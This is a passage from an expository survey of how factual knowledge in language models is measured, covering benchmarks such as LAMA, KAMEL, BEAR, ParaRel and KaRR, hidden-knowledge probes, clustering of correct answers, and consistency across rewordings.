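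The exact matching that marked BERT-large wrong for "dogs" would also reject "Labour" when the listed answer is "Labor". It can also reject a different true answer. In an example from *LM-CORE* (2022), "Michelangelo is a ___ by profession", "poet" is marked correct but "painter" and "architect" are not. Some later tests skip Petroni and colleagues' step of deleting other listed answers. Jiang and colleagues note that they use a single correct answer even for people who speak several languages.

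It is hard to tell how much this lowers the LAMA score, because nobody has counted the true answers missing from the data. Kalo and Fichtel report in *KAMEL* that only 1,035 of the 31,479 questions in the T-REx part (about 3%) have more than one recorded answer, so the recorded alternatives can't have lowered any model's score much.

LAMA's restriction to one-token answers creates a different problem, because the remaining facts have unusually common words as answers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample of almost four million Wikidata facts for LAMA's 41 relations, and in 47% of them the object takes more than one token. They accepted any recorded object as correct and measured coverage instead of P@1. Coverage is the share of facts that BERT can supply if it starts with its most confident answers and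 stops when precision falls below 90%.

BERT did far worse on this sample than on LAMA. Coverage fell from 60% to 1% for the capitals of countries and regions and from 52% to 4% for the headquarters of organizations, but only from 68% to 61% for native languages. BERT could not produce answers of several tokens, so it could not answer much of the sample correctly. The sample also includes many subjects without a Wikipedia page, which LAMA leaves out. Fairer sampling therefore lowered the scores, even though the grading was more generous.

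*KAMEL* shows the same thing with models that can write answers of any length. Kalo and Fichtel took 200 test questions for each of 234 relations and accepted alternative names, such as "USA" for "United States of America". Each question follows up to ten solved examples, from which the model can pick up the format. The model may list several answers. Suppose the data contain five languages for Natalie Portman, and the model lists four, three of them correct. Its precision is 3/4 and its coverage is 3/5, which combine into an F-score of 67%.

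The largest model Kalo and Fichtel tested, OPT-13b, scored 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on *KAMEL*. Part of the difference comes from *KAMEL*'s new relations, but the model scored only 24.0% even on the 40 relations that both tests share. Accepting alternative names made little difference, since the overall *KAMEL* score would have been 16.1% without them. The gap mostly reflects harder facts, because *KAMEL* includes small towns and other obscure answers and leaves out most subjects whose names contain the answer. The format may also have lowered the model's score. Most of the solved examples show a single answer, and Kalo and Fichtel suggest that the model often couldn't determine that it should give more.

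In BEAR, Wiland and colleagues avoid most of these problems by choosing the questions carefully. They started with *KAMEL*'s relations, discarded two-thirds of them, and kept no N-M relations. Each answer within a relation is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by favouring one answer. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer and preferred subjects that many people look up on Wikipedia. BEAR ranks whole statements, so it can handle answers with several tokens.

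On BEAR, random guessing would score 4.7%, BERT-large scores 19.9%, and Llama-2-13b, a model from 2023, scores 66.9%. Wiland and colleagues compared the same relations in LAMA and BEAR with the same method and found the BEAR facts harder. BERT-base did very well on manufacturers in LAMA but much worse in BEAR, as one would expect if it had been copying "Fiat" from the car's name.

BEAR uses three templates for each relation and reports the average score. Overall scores vary by little more than a point between templates, but scores within individual relations can differ greatly. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals falls by about 80% when "The capital of [X] is [Y]" becomes "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Llama 2 models show no such fall. Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain BERT's result.

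### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A model that fails a question under every reasonable wording, with a fair grader, may still hold information that would let it recognize the right answer. To measure this, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) starts by comparing many answers instead of relying on a single one.

For a question q, let A be a set of correct answers and B a set of plausible wrong ones, and let S be some method of scoring an answer with the help of the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

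$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,b)]$$

The result depends on S. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the tester asks whether the answer is correct. An internal method may also use the model's intermediate computations. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from these computations whether an answer is correct as the model processes the question and answer. They trained the probe on other questions so that it couldn't learn the test answers during training. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

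One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There are two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them gets three of the eight pairs right, and adjusting for length gets two. Asking the model whether each answer is true gets five, and the probe gets all eight.

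The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

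For about 7% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. These facts would score zero on P@1 under any grading scheme. They are also hard to use. Choosing the model's most likely word at each step answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the testers added the correct answer to the samples, the figure rose to 32.0%, but in ordinary use the correct answer isn't available to add.

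More recent results cast doubt on how much of this knowledge is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. It answered "YES" every time, scoring 50%. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in 96% of pairs, and the model's own output probabilities for "YES" and "NO" already did so in 89%. The model was biased toward "YES", and shifting its threshold by one fixed amount raised its accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was less than one point.

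That error can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with output probabilities from the start. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues casts more doubt on the results. When models wrote out conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe may therefore detect what an answer looks like. The names of companies and spouses can contain fewer of these clues than whole sentences, so it isn't clear how much of the 40% the clues could explain.

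*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that predictors trained on several models' past answers predicted correctness about as well as probes of the model in question. If that holds for facts like these, the probe may partly detect which questions are easy for models in general. But K compares candidates for the same question, so question difficulty alone can't produce a high score. *LUMOS* (2026) raises the separate problem that studies of both answers and internal states rarely check what was in the model's training data. Without that check, a tester can't distinguish a fact the model learned but can't express from one it inferred from other clues.

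### What fairer marking can't repair

Testers can reduce most of these errors without giving up P@1. They can include equal numbers of each answer so that prompt bias isn't rewarded, use several templates in case one is poor, and accept synonyms so that correct answers aren't marked wrong for how they are written. The same method can also cover hidden knowledge if testers score each fact with K instead of 0 or 1.

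However good the prompts are, each precision@1 result covers only one fact. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023) object to the metric for this reason in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*. Gekhman and colleagues accept that their definition of knowledge has the same limit. They write that to conclude that a model knows Paris is the capital of France, one might also check that it knows Paris is in France. Their measure, K, can be perfect for the first fact even when the model gets the second wrong.

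## What an average over separate facts hides

Averaging scores over separate facts also hides which facts a model gets right together. Two models can have the same P@1 but completely different gaps in their knowledge.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test asks 20 questions about 10 pairs of siblings, and nobody in it has more than one sibling. For Nora and Emil, the questions are "Nora's only sibling is ___" and "Emil's only sibling is ___". Both of these models answer 10 of the 20 questions correctly:

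| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with both answers right | 5 | 0 |
| Pairs with one answer right | 0 | 10 |
| Pairs with neither answer right | 5 | 0 |
| P@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Both-right rate | 50% | 0% |

The both-right rate is the share of pairs for which the model answers both questions correctly. P@1 can't distinguish the two models because it adds up the 20 marks regardless of which questions are paired.

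Model B's right answers cover all 10 pairs and Model A's cover only five, so someone with an answer key would find more siblings among Model B's answers. Without a key, Model B's answers are hard to use. If it gives Emil as Nora's only sibling and Paul as Emil's only sibling, at least one answer must be wrong, and the user can't tell which. Model B's answers contradict each other like this on every pair, and Model A's do on at most five.

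### How much the average leaves open

Suppose a model gets a share p of the first questions right and a share q of the second. Its both-right rate must then lie between two limits:

$$\max(0,\ p+q-1) \ \le\ \text{both-right rate} \ \le\ \min(p,\ q)$$

The upper limit holds because every pair with both answers right counts toward both p and q. The lower limit is reached when no pair contains two mistakes. The model misses the first question in 1 − p of the pairs and the second in 1 − q, so (1 − p) + (1 − q) of the pairs then contain a mistake, and the remaining p + q − 1 have both answers right. If p and q are both 50%, the limits are 0% and 50%, so Models A and B are the two extremes.

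Real models usually fall somewhere between. Oji and colleagues tested a model in English and Persian. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, the model would be right in both for 0.526 × 0.466, or 24.5%, of the facts. It was right in both for 31.4%, so its right answers overlapped more than chance would predict, but much less than the possible maximum of 46.6%.

The same reasoning works for groups of n related facts. If the model's accuracy is p at each position in the group, the share of groups it gets completely right lies between these limits:

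$$\max(0,\ 1-n(1-p)) \ \le\ \text{all-right rate} \ \le\ p$$

| Accuracy on single facts | Pairs: possible range | Pairs: if independent | Groups of ten: possible range | Groups of ten: if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0–50% | 25% | 0–50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 60–80% | 64% | 0–80% | 11% |
| 90% | 80–90% | 81% | 0–90% | 35% |
| 98% | 96–98% | 96% | 80–98% | 82% |

A model that gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong has a P@1 of 98%, wherever the mistakes fall. If the questions are in 100 groups of ten, the mistakes could fill two groups and leave the other 98 perfect, or fall in 20 different groups and leave only 80 perfect.

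As models improve, P@1 nearly determines the share of pairs a model gets completely right, but it still allows a wide range of values for larger groups. For groups of n facts and a P@1 of p, the width of that range is (n − 1)(1 − p) until the lower limit reaches zero. With 50 facts in a group, a model could score 98% without getting any group completely right. Current models also score well below 98% on hard questions. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on the revised AA-Omniscience is 79%, and if those questions came in pairs, it could get both right in anywhere from 58% to 79% of the pairs.

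### Whether knowledge comes in clusters

A model is near the top of its range if its right answers tend to fall in the same groups, and near the bottom if they are scattered. *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such clusters in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Of the five knowledge graphs it used, three contain general facts from Wikidata, one covers genes, drugs and diseases, and one covers American politics.

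They turned each triple into a statement, asked the model whether it was true or false, and gave a mark of 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". An entity's score K is the average mark over all the triples that mention it. They then compared each entity v with its neighbours N(v), the entities that share a triple with it:

$$H(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} |K(v) - K(u)|$$

If Nora's score is 0.5 and her two neighbours score 0.5 and 1, the differences are 0 and 0.5, so H is 0.75. An H of 1 means an entity and its neighbours all have the same score. Sahu and colleagues call this similarity knowledge homophily, after the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves.

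The entity scores peaked at 0, 0.5 and 1. For Llama, the middle peak came mostly from entities with only two triples, one marked "True" and one "False". Entities with more links tended to score higher, probably because training texts mention them more often. H usually peaked at about 0.8, and its average was above 0.5 for every model and graph.

Every statement behind these figures is true, so a model that always answered "True" would give every entity a score of 1 and every neighbourhood an H of 1 without knowing anything. The models clearly didn't do that. In a follow-up, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025), the small model Llama 3 8B accepted only 17.8% of the biomedical statements and 63.3% of those from T-REx. But a model could also accept statements about familiar names and reject the rest. Familiar entities are often neighbours, so this would produce clusters even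 if the model couldn't tell a true statement about a famous person from a false one. Adding false statements to the test would distinguish familiarity from knowledge, but neither paper includes any.

The follow-up also compares each entity with the same number of entities drawn at random from the graph. On every graph, real neighbours were more alike than random entities, by a statistically significant margin. This rules out uniform "True" answers as the explanation, because they would make random entities just as similar.

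It doesn't rule out an effect of the scoring itself. Two neighbours share at least one triple, and its mark counts toward both of their scores. Suppose that every entity has two triples and that the marks are coin tosses. Two random entities then differ by 0.375 on average, which gives a similarity of 0.625. Two neighbours differ by 0.25 on average, because half of each score is the same mark, so their similarity is 0.75 even though there is no clustering. The effect would be smaller in the real graphs, where entities average between 8 and 36 links, but many entities have far fewer. Leaving out shared triples when comparing two neighbours would remove the problem.

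Another result in the first paper suggests that links add little to predictions of an entity's score. Sahu and colleagues trained one program to predict the score from the entity's name alone and others that could also use the graph. On the general and biomedical graphs, the name-only program was off by 0.14 to 0.22 on average, and using the graph reduced this error by 0.01 to 0.03. Models plausibly know a lot about some subjects and little about others, but these experiments don't establish how strongly their knowledge clusters.

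### What clustering does to a sample

If a model's marks for the same entity tend to agree, a second question about that entity adds less information than a question about a new one. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They measure it with the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives this approximation for groups of equal size m:

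$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in marks that lies between groups. It is 0 when marks in the same group are no more alike than marks from different groups, and 1 when all the marks in each group are identical. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative.

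The next table assumes a test with 1,000 triples, ten for each of 100 entities, and a model that scores 50%. The values of ρ are illustrative, not measured.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated triples | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | ±6.0 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 | ±9.8 points |

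If the correlation within clusters (ρ) is 0.3, a researcher who ignores the clusters would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. The average isn't biased, but a small lead over another model may be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this with Anthropic's models on tests whose questions come in groups. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, which make DROP's questions equivalent to about 1,030 unrelated ones and MGSM's 2,500 equivalent to about 710. MGSM's ratio implies a ρ of roughly 0.28. None of these tests consists of triples, so the figures show only that values like those in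 the table can occur.

Facts can also cluster by relation. LAMA's 34,039 T-REx facts belong to 41 relations, and all the facts in a relation use the same template. If ρ within relations were only 0.1, the pooled facts would provide as much evidence about how a model does on relations outside the test as about 400 unrelated facts would.

The same ρ also determines the both-right rate. For pairs with accuracy p on each question, it is

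$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

For a pair, ρ is the correlation between the two marks, which can be negative. When p is 50%, the share of pairs with both answers correct is 50% if ρ is 1 (Model A), 25% if ρ is 0, and 0% if ρ is −1 (Model B). P@1 estimates p and contains no information about ρ, however many questions the test has.

### Facts that nobody asked about

A list of triples also tests only what its makers thought to include, a problem that a larger or better-spread sample can't solve. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, the psychological term for judging by the examples that come to mind most easily. They found, for instance, that GPT-4o-mini could state many facts about people's hobbies, which Wikidata has no relation for.

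The alternative is to let the model choose the facts. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, developed a method they call LMCrawl and tried it on GPT-3. It works outward from a single entity:

1. Ask the model which relations apply to the entity. For Alan Turing, these might include place of birth and education.
2. Ask for the objects of each relation, using several wordings and allowing "Don't know" as an answer.
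3. Treat the objects as new entities and repeat.

Between 82% and 92% of the resulting triples were correct, depending on the test. Cohen and colleagues couldn't measure coverage because that would have required a complete list of true facts. Wikidata wasn't complete enough, since it lacked many of the correct facts that GPT-3 produced.

Hu and colleagues simplified the procedure to one request per entity, for all the model's knowledge about it, and ran it on a much larger scale. Starting from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, they obtained 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500, and called the result GPTKB. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of about the same size, built from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

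*Beyond Questions*, by Giordano and Razniewski, turns this approach into a benchmark that can measure coverage. They selected 10,000 entities from Wikipedia at random, after filtering out short articles and ambiguous names. For each one, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and had a language model extract reference triples from the article and from short excerpts of the web documents. This gave about 110 triples per entity. They then asked the models under test for everything they knew about 500 of the entities and computed two shares:

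- Precision is the share of the model's triples that the collected texts support.
- Coverage is the share of the reference triples that follow from what the model stated.

Another language model, Gemma 4 26B, judged precision and coverage, using 1,000 sampled triples for each. In a small check, it agreed with human judges 84% of the time on precision and 75% on coverage. The table shows results for some of the 20 models, as percentages averaged over five runs.

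| Model | Precision | Coverage | F-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

GPT-5 Nano has the highest precision of all 20 models and one of the lowest F-scores, because it outputs so few triples. No model covered more than 35% of the reference triples.

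Low coverage doesn't mean that the models lack the other facts. When Giordano and Razniewski set Claude Opus 4.6 to reason for longer, its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at the low setting, compared with 15 at the high setting. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people in a separate set, possibly because of safety training. Both results probably reflect how readily the model answers. Answering more readily can also produce false claims. When asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

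The reference texts are incomplete too. In a check on 100 entities, 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information found in 200 documents. The texts therefore lack support for some true statements, and a model's precision is probably higher than its score. Across all models, the judge classified 24.2% of the sampled statements as neither supported nor contradicted, and only 11.5% as contradicted.

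How unverifiable claims are counted makes a large difference. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, and 30.5% were unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with a score of about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and attribute the gap to availability bias. But choosing from four options is also easier than writing an article. The share of contradicted claims stays below about 2%, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the model makes no more false claims about obscure subjects, because Wikipedia is unlikely to contradict a false claim about an obscure subject.

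Free elicitation also gives different results each time. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics. The runs produced similar numbers of entities, but any two runs on ancient Babylon shared only about a third of their entities by exact match, and any two on the German stock index DAX 40 shared about half. Some of the differences were only in wording. When the three models behind LLMpedia started from the same entity, just 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections, though part of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. A fact missing from one collection may well appear in the next, so *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for building such collections on any topic, treats them as a lower bound on what a model knows.

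A collection this large can be checked for pairs like the siblings in the invented test. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) checked whether symmetric relations in GPTKB v1.5 appear in both directions. Only 23% of sibling triples and 16% of spouse triples do. The first GPTKB was even more one-sided, with only 8,000 of its 318,000 spouse triples mirrored. At first glance, both collections look much more like Model B than Model A.

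An unstated fact isn't a wrong answer, however, and the same person may appear under two names. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouse statements. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, nothing in 13% and a wrong name in the rest, so the gaps aren't just omissions. But some of the 100 marriages may be invented, since only about 75% of the triples in GPTKB v1.5 were verifiably true, and an invented marriage has no correct name to recall. The test also doesn't show that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, as Ghosh and colleagues conclude, because it asked the model to recall a name. A test of symmetry would give the model one statement and ask whether the other follows.

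## Agreement across rewordings of one fact

A model can also give contradictory answers about a single fact. BERT-large correctly completes "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but completes "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with "Madagascar" and "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person" with "Luxembourg". A tester who only wants a fair P@1 would look for the wording that the model answers best. The simplest structured metrics keep all the wordings and score the answers together. A rewording is about the most immediate consequence of a fact, so a model that answers one incorrectly doesn't know the fact under the strict definition of knowledge.

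### ParaRel and its scores

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested consistency with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation. They started with LAMA's own templates, added the LPAQA prompts that express the same relation, took more from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students checked 156 of the rewordings and accepted 95.5% as equivalent to LAMA's template.

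Unlike LAMA, ParaRel also limits the model to answers that occur in the data for the relation being tested. Otherwise, the model might complete "Homeland originally aired on ___" with "TV", which is sensible but isn't the name of a network. ParaRel also differs from LAMA in that it scores consistency only on the 31 N-1 relations, because two different answers can both be right in an N-M relation.

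Suppose a relation has n templates, and let a₁ to aₙ be the model's answers for one fact. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of templates, and consistency is the share of pairs with the same answer:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a_l]$$

Consistent accuracy is stricter. It scores a fact 1 if the answer is correct under every template and 0 otherwise. Elazar and colleagues average both scores over relations, as LAMA does.

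Four wordings of the fact that Nora was born in Graz might be "Nora was born in ___", "Nora's birthplace is ___", "Nora is a native of ___" and "Nora originally comes from ___". These make six pairs of wordings.

| The four answers | Pairs that agree | Consistency | Right at least once | Consistent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graz, Graz, Graz, Graz | 6 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Graz, Graz, Graz, Linz | 3 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
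| Graz, Graz, Linz, Linz | 2 | 33% | 1 | 0 |
| Graz, Linz, Vienna, Salzburg | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Linz, Linz, Linz, Linz | 6 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If three of four answers agree and one differs, consistency is 50%, because three of the six pairs don't match. With nine wordings, close to ParaRel's average, one differing answer causes mismatches in 8 of 36 pairs, so consistency is 78%. A consistency of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers are wrong.

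### Three estimates of what BERT-large knew

BERT-large's consistency was 61.1%. It gave the right answer for 65.7% of the facts under at least one wording, for 48.1% under LAMA's wording, and for 29.5% under every wording. (The 48.1% is higher than BERT-large's LAMA score mainly because the model had fewer answers to choose from.) The model was right under some wordings and wrong under others for about 36% of the facts, so whether it counts as knowing one of these facts depends on the wording used to test it.

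The 65.7% is an estimate of how much the model has stored in any form a prompt can reach. Elazar and colleagues conclude from the remaining third that the model hadn't stored a large part of these facts. But extra attempts also produce lucky guesses, as with the LPAQA prompts, and here the list of possible answers is short. For a relation with five candidates, such as the continents, guessing at random on each of nine wordings would give the right answer at least once for 87% of the facts.

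A user who sticks to one particular sentence gets the 48.1%, but a user who doesn't know which sentence works best can rely only on the 29.5%. Lucky guesses hardly affect the 29.5% unless the model makes the same guess every time, but a single clumsy template can remove a fact that the model otherwise gets right.

The highest and lowest figures also depend on the number of wordings. Each new wording can only raise the share of facts the model gets right at least once, and can only lower the share it always gets right, so results from test sets with different numbers of wordings are hard to compare. Pairwise consistency doesn't have this problem, as long as the new wordings are similar to the old ones.

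BERT-large gave the same answer to both rewordings in a pair more often for facts it got right at least once (65.2% of pairs) than for facts it never got right (48.1%). Dividing the facts this way tends to narrow the gap, because a model that varies its answers has more chances to hit the right one. The model therefore seems to have been more consistent on facts it had learned. Its consistency also differed widely between relations, at 92% for capitals and 44% for owners.

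### Why agreement alone is no evidence of knowledge

In the last row of the table for Nora, the consistency is perfect and every answer is wrong. This happens with real facts too. BERT-large predicts "Microsoft" as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for three different wordings, even though the right answer, Yahoo, is in the product's name.

Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that, like LAMA's frequency baseline, always gives a relation's most common answer. Its answer is therefore the same for every fact in the relation, however the fact is worded.

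| | Right under LAMA's wording | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |

The baseline has the highest consistency in the table, although it has no information about any subject. It also beats both versions of RoBERTa on consistent accuracy. RoBERTa-base was right far more often than the baseline under the standard wording, but it fell behind when a fact counted only if the model got every wording right. A model's consistent accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score on the same facts.

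Training a model only for consistency can push it toward the baseline's behaviour, so comparing models on consistency alone can favour a less accurate one. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on three relations to give similar probabilities under all the wordings of a fact, then tested it on 25 other relations. With this objective alone, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9% and consistent accuracy fell from 27.3% to 9.1%. When they also kept training the model on completed sentences, consistency rose only to 64.0%, but accuracy rose slightly, to 47.4%, and consistent accuracy rose to 33.2%.

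### Larger models and a cleaner test

Some disagreements in ParaRel aren't contradictions. Elazar and colleagues say that a model can name a city under one wording and its country under another without contradicting itself, but their program compares the answers as text and counts this as a disagreement. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), Hagström, Saynova and colleagues found overlapping answers, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland", in 12 relations. They also found awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and subjects listed with two different answers. The SNES-CD, a games console, is listed once as a product of Sony and once as a product of Nintendo.

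They removed the duplicates, which left 30 relations, but kept the overlapping answers and awkward templates and measured their effects separately. Both affected consistency in every model they tested. It is reasonable to expect a model to handle "died at Edinburgh", since people can, but a failure there shows sensitivity to language more than a lack of knowledge.

On the cleaned data, BERT-large had an accuracy of 48%, a consistency of 60% and a consistent accuracy of 29%. LLaMA-65B, which is about 200 times larger, reached 75%, 71% and 43%. Its accuracy was 27 points higher than BERT-large's, but its consistency was only 11 points higher. Within the LLaMA family, going from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised consistency by just four points.

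Hagström and colleagues also tested Atlas, a model that looks up 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers. The smaller version, with 330 million parameters, reached a consistency of 74% and an accuracy of 80%. Without the passages, it fell to 60% and 41%, though it wasn't designed to run without them. Even with the passages, Atlas got only 42% of the facts right under every wording.

### Combining many prompts into one score

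A tester can also combine the probabilities of the right answer under many prompts, rather than count agreements. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, by Dong, Xu and colleagues, does this with a score called KaRR. The prompts vary the names of the subject and object as well as the wording of the relation. This matters because a model may answer correctly under only one of a person's names. Alpaca-7B, for instance, gave Shakespeare's job as playwright but gave the job of the "Swan of Avon", his nickname, as boatman.

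KaRR compares the probability of the object o given both the subject s and the relation r with its probability when one of the two is missing:

$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

For Shakespeare's occupation, P(o | s) is the average probability of "playwright" after prompts about Shakespeare and various relations, such as "Shakespeare married a ___". P(o | r) is its average probability after prompts about other people's occupations. If the full prompts give "playwright" a probability of 0.30 and the other two averages are 0.01 and 0.03, the ratios are 30 and 10, and KaRR is the square root of 300, or about 17. A model that answered "playwright" for everybody would have a second ratio of about 1, so KaRR corrects for prompt bias, which consistency can't do.

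A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22, and a model's overall score is the share of facts above that threshold. On 10,691 facts from 600 relations, GPT2-XL scored 12.3%, LLaMA-65B 14.6% and OPT-175B 23.1%. Dong and colleagues chose the threshold so that GPT2-XL's share of known facts would match human raters' judgement. They also compared the scores for 410 individual facts with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for KaRR and 0.22 for ParaRel's consistent accuracy.

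The threshold may work less well for other models, because Dong and colleagues set it using only GPT2-XL. KaRR is also a ratio, so it can be large even when the answer is very unlikely. If mentioning the subject and relation raises the probability of a rare answer from 0.0001 to 0.003, KaRR is 30 and the fact counts as known, although the model would give that answer only about three times in a thousand. Because KaRR averages over wordings, a few good prompts can be enough for a fact to count as known.

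*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* introduces BELIEF, a benchmark that uses MyriadLAMA, a set of 4,100 templates for 41 relations. For each relation, the researchers wrote five templates and had GPT-4 reword each one 19 times. BELIEF repeatedly picks wordings at random and reports average accuracy, how much the accuracy varies, pairwise consistency, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The next table gives the percentage of facts that two models got right.

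| Model | Average over wordings | Best template for each relation | At least one wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, no solved examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four solved examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

The solved examples used the same template as the question but concerned other facts. Adding them more than doubled Llama's average but hardly changed the share of facts it got right at least once. Llama gave a one-word reply 92% of the time with examples and only 16% without them. Much of its instability therefore came from not recognizing what kind of answer the prompt required, and is weak evidence of how firmly it had learned the facts.

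BELIEF's consistency score can also count two correct answers as a disagreement. With four solved examples and five templates, Llama 3 70B had an average accuracy of 82.1% and a consistency of 46.4%. If each answer is right 82.1% of the time, both answers in a pair must be right at least 64.2% of the time. So in at least 17.8% of the pairs, the program accepted both answers as correct but counted them as disagreeing. This can happen because MyriadLAMA includes N-M relations and accepts several names for the same thing. For example, a model loses consistency if it says John Lennon played the guitar under one wording and the piano under another, even though both answers are correct.

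### Steady averages, changing answers

Current chat models still change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, including SimpleQA, and discarded any rewordings that failed two automatic checks of meaning. They asked 13 models the questions and always took the most probable reply, so random sampling couldn't explain the differences.

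GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly and averaged 37.4% over all the wordings. The average barely changed because gains and losses cancelled out, but grades on individual questions varied much more. For 29.7% of questions, at least two wordings led to different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted). For 13.9%, the grade under the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings.

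These figures aren't directly comparable with ParaRel's consistency, because Faghih and colleagues compare the grades of the answers rather than the answers themselves. If a model outputs "Linz" and then "Salzburg" for someone born in Graz, the question counts as stable because both answers are incorrect.

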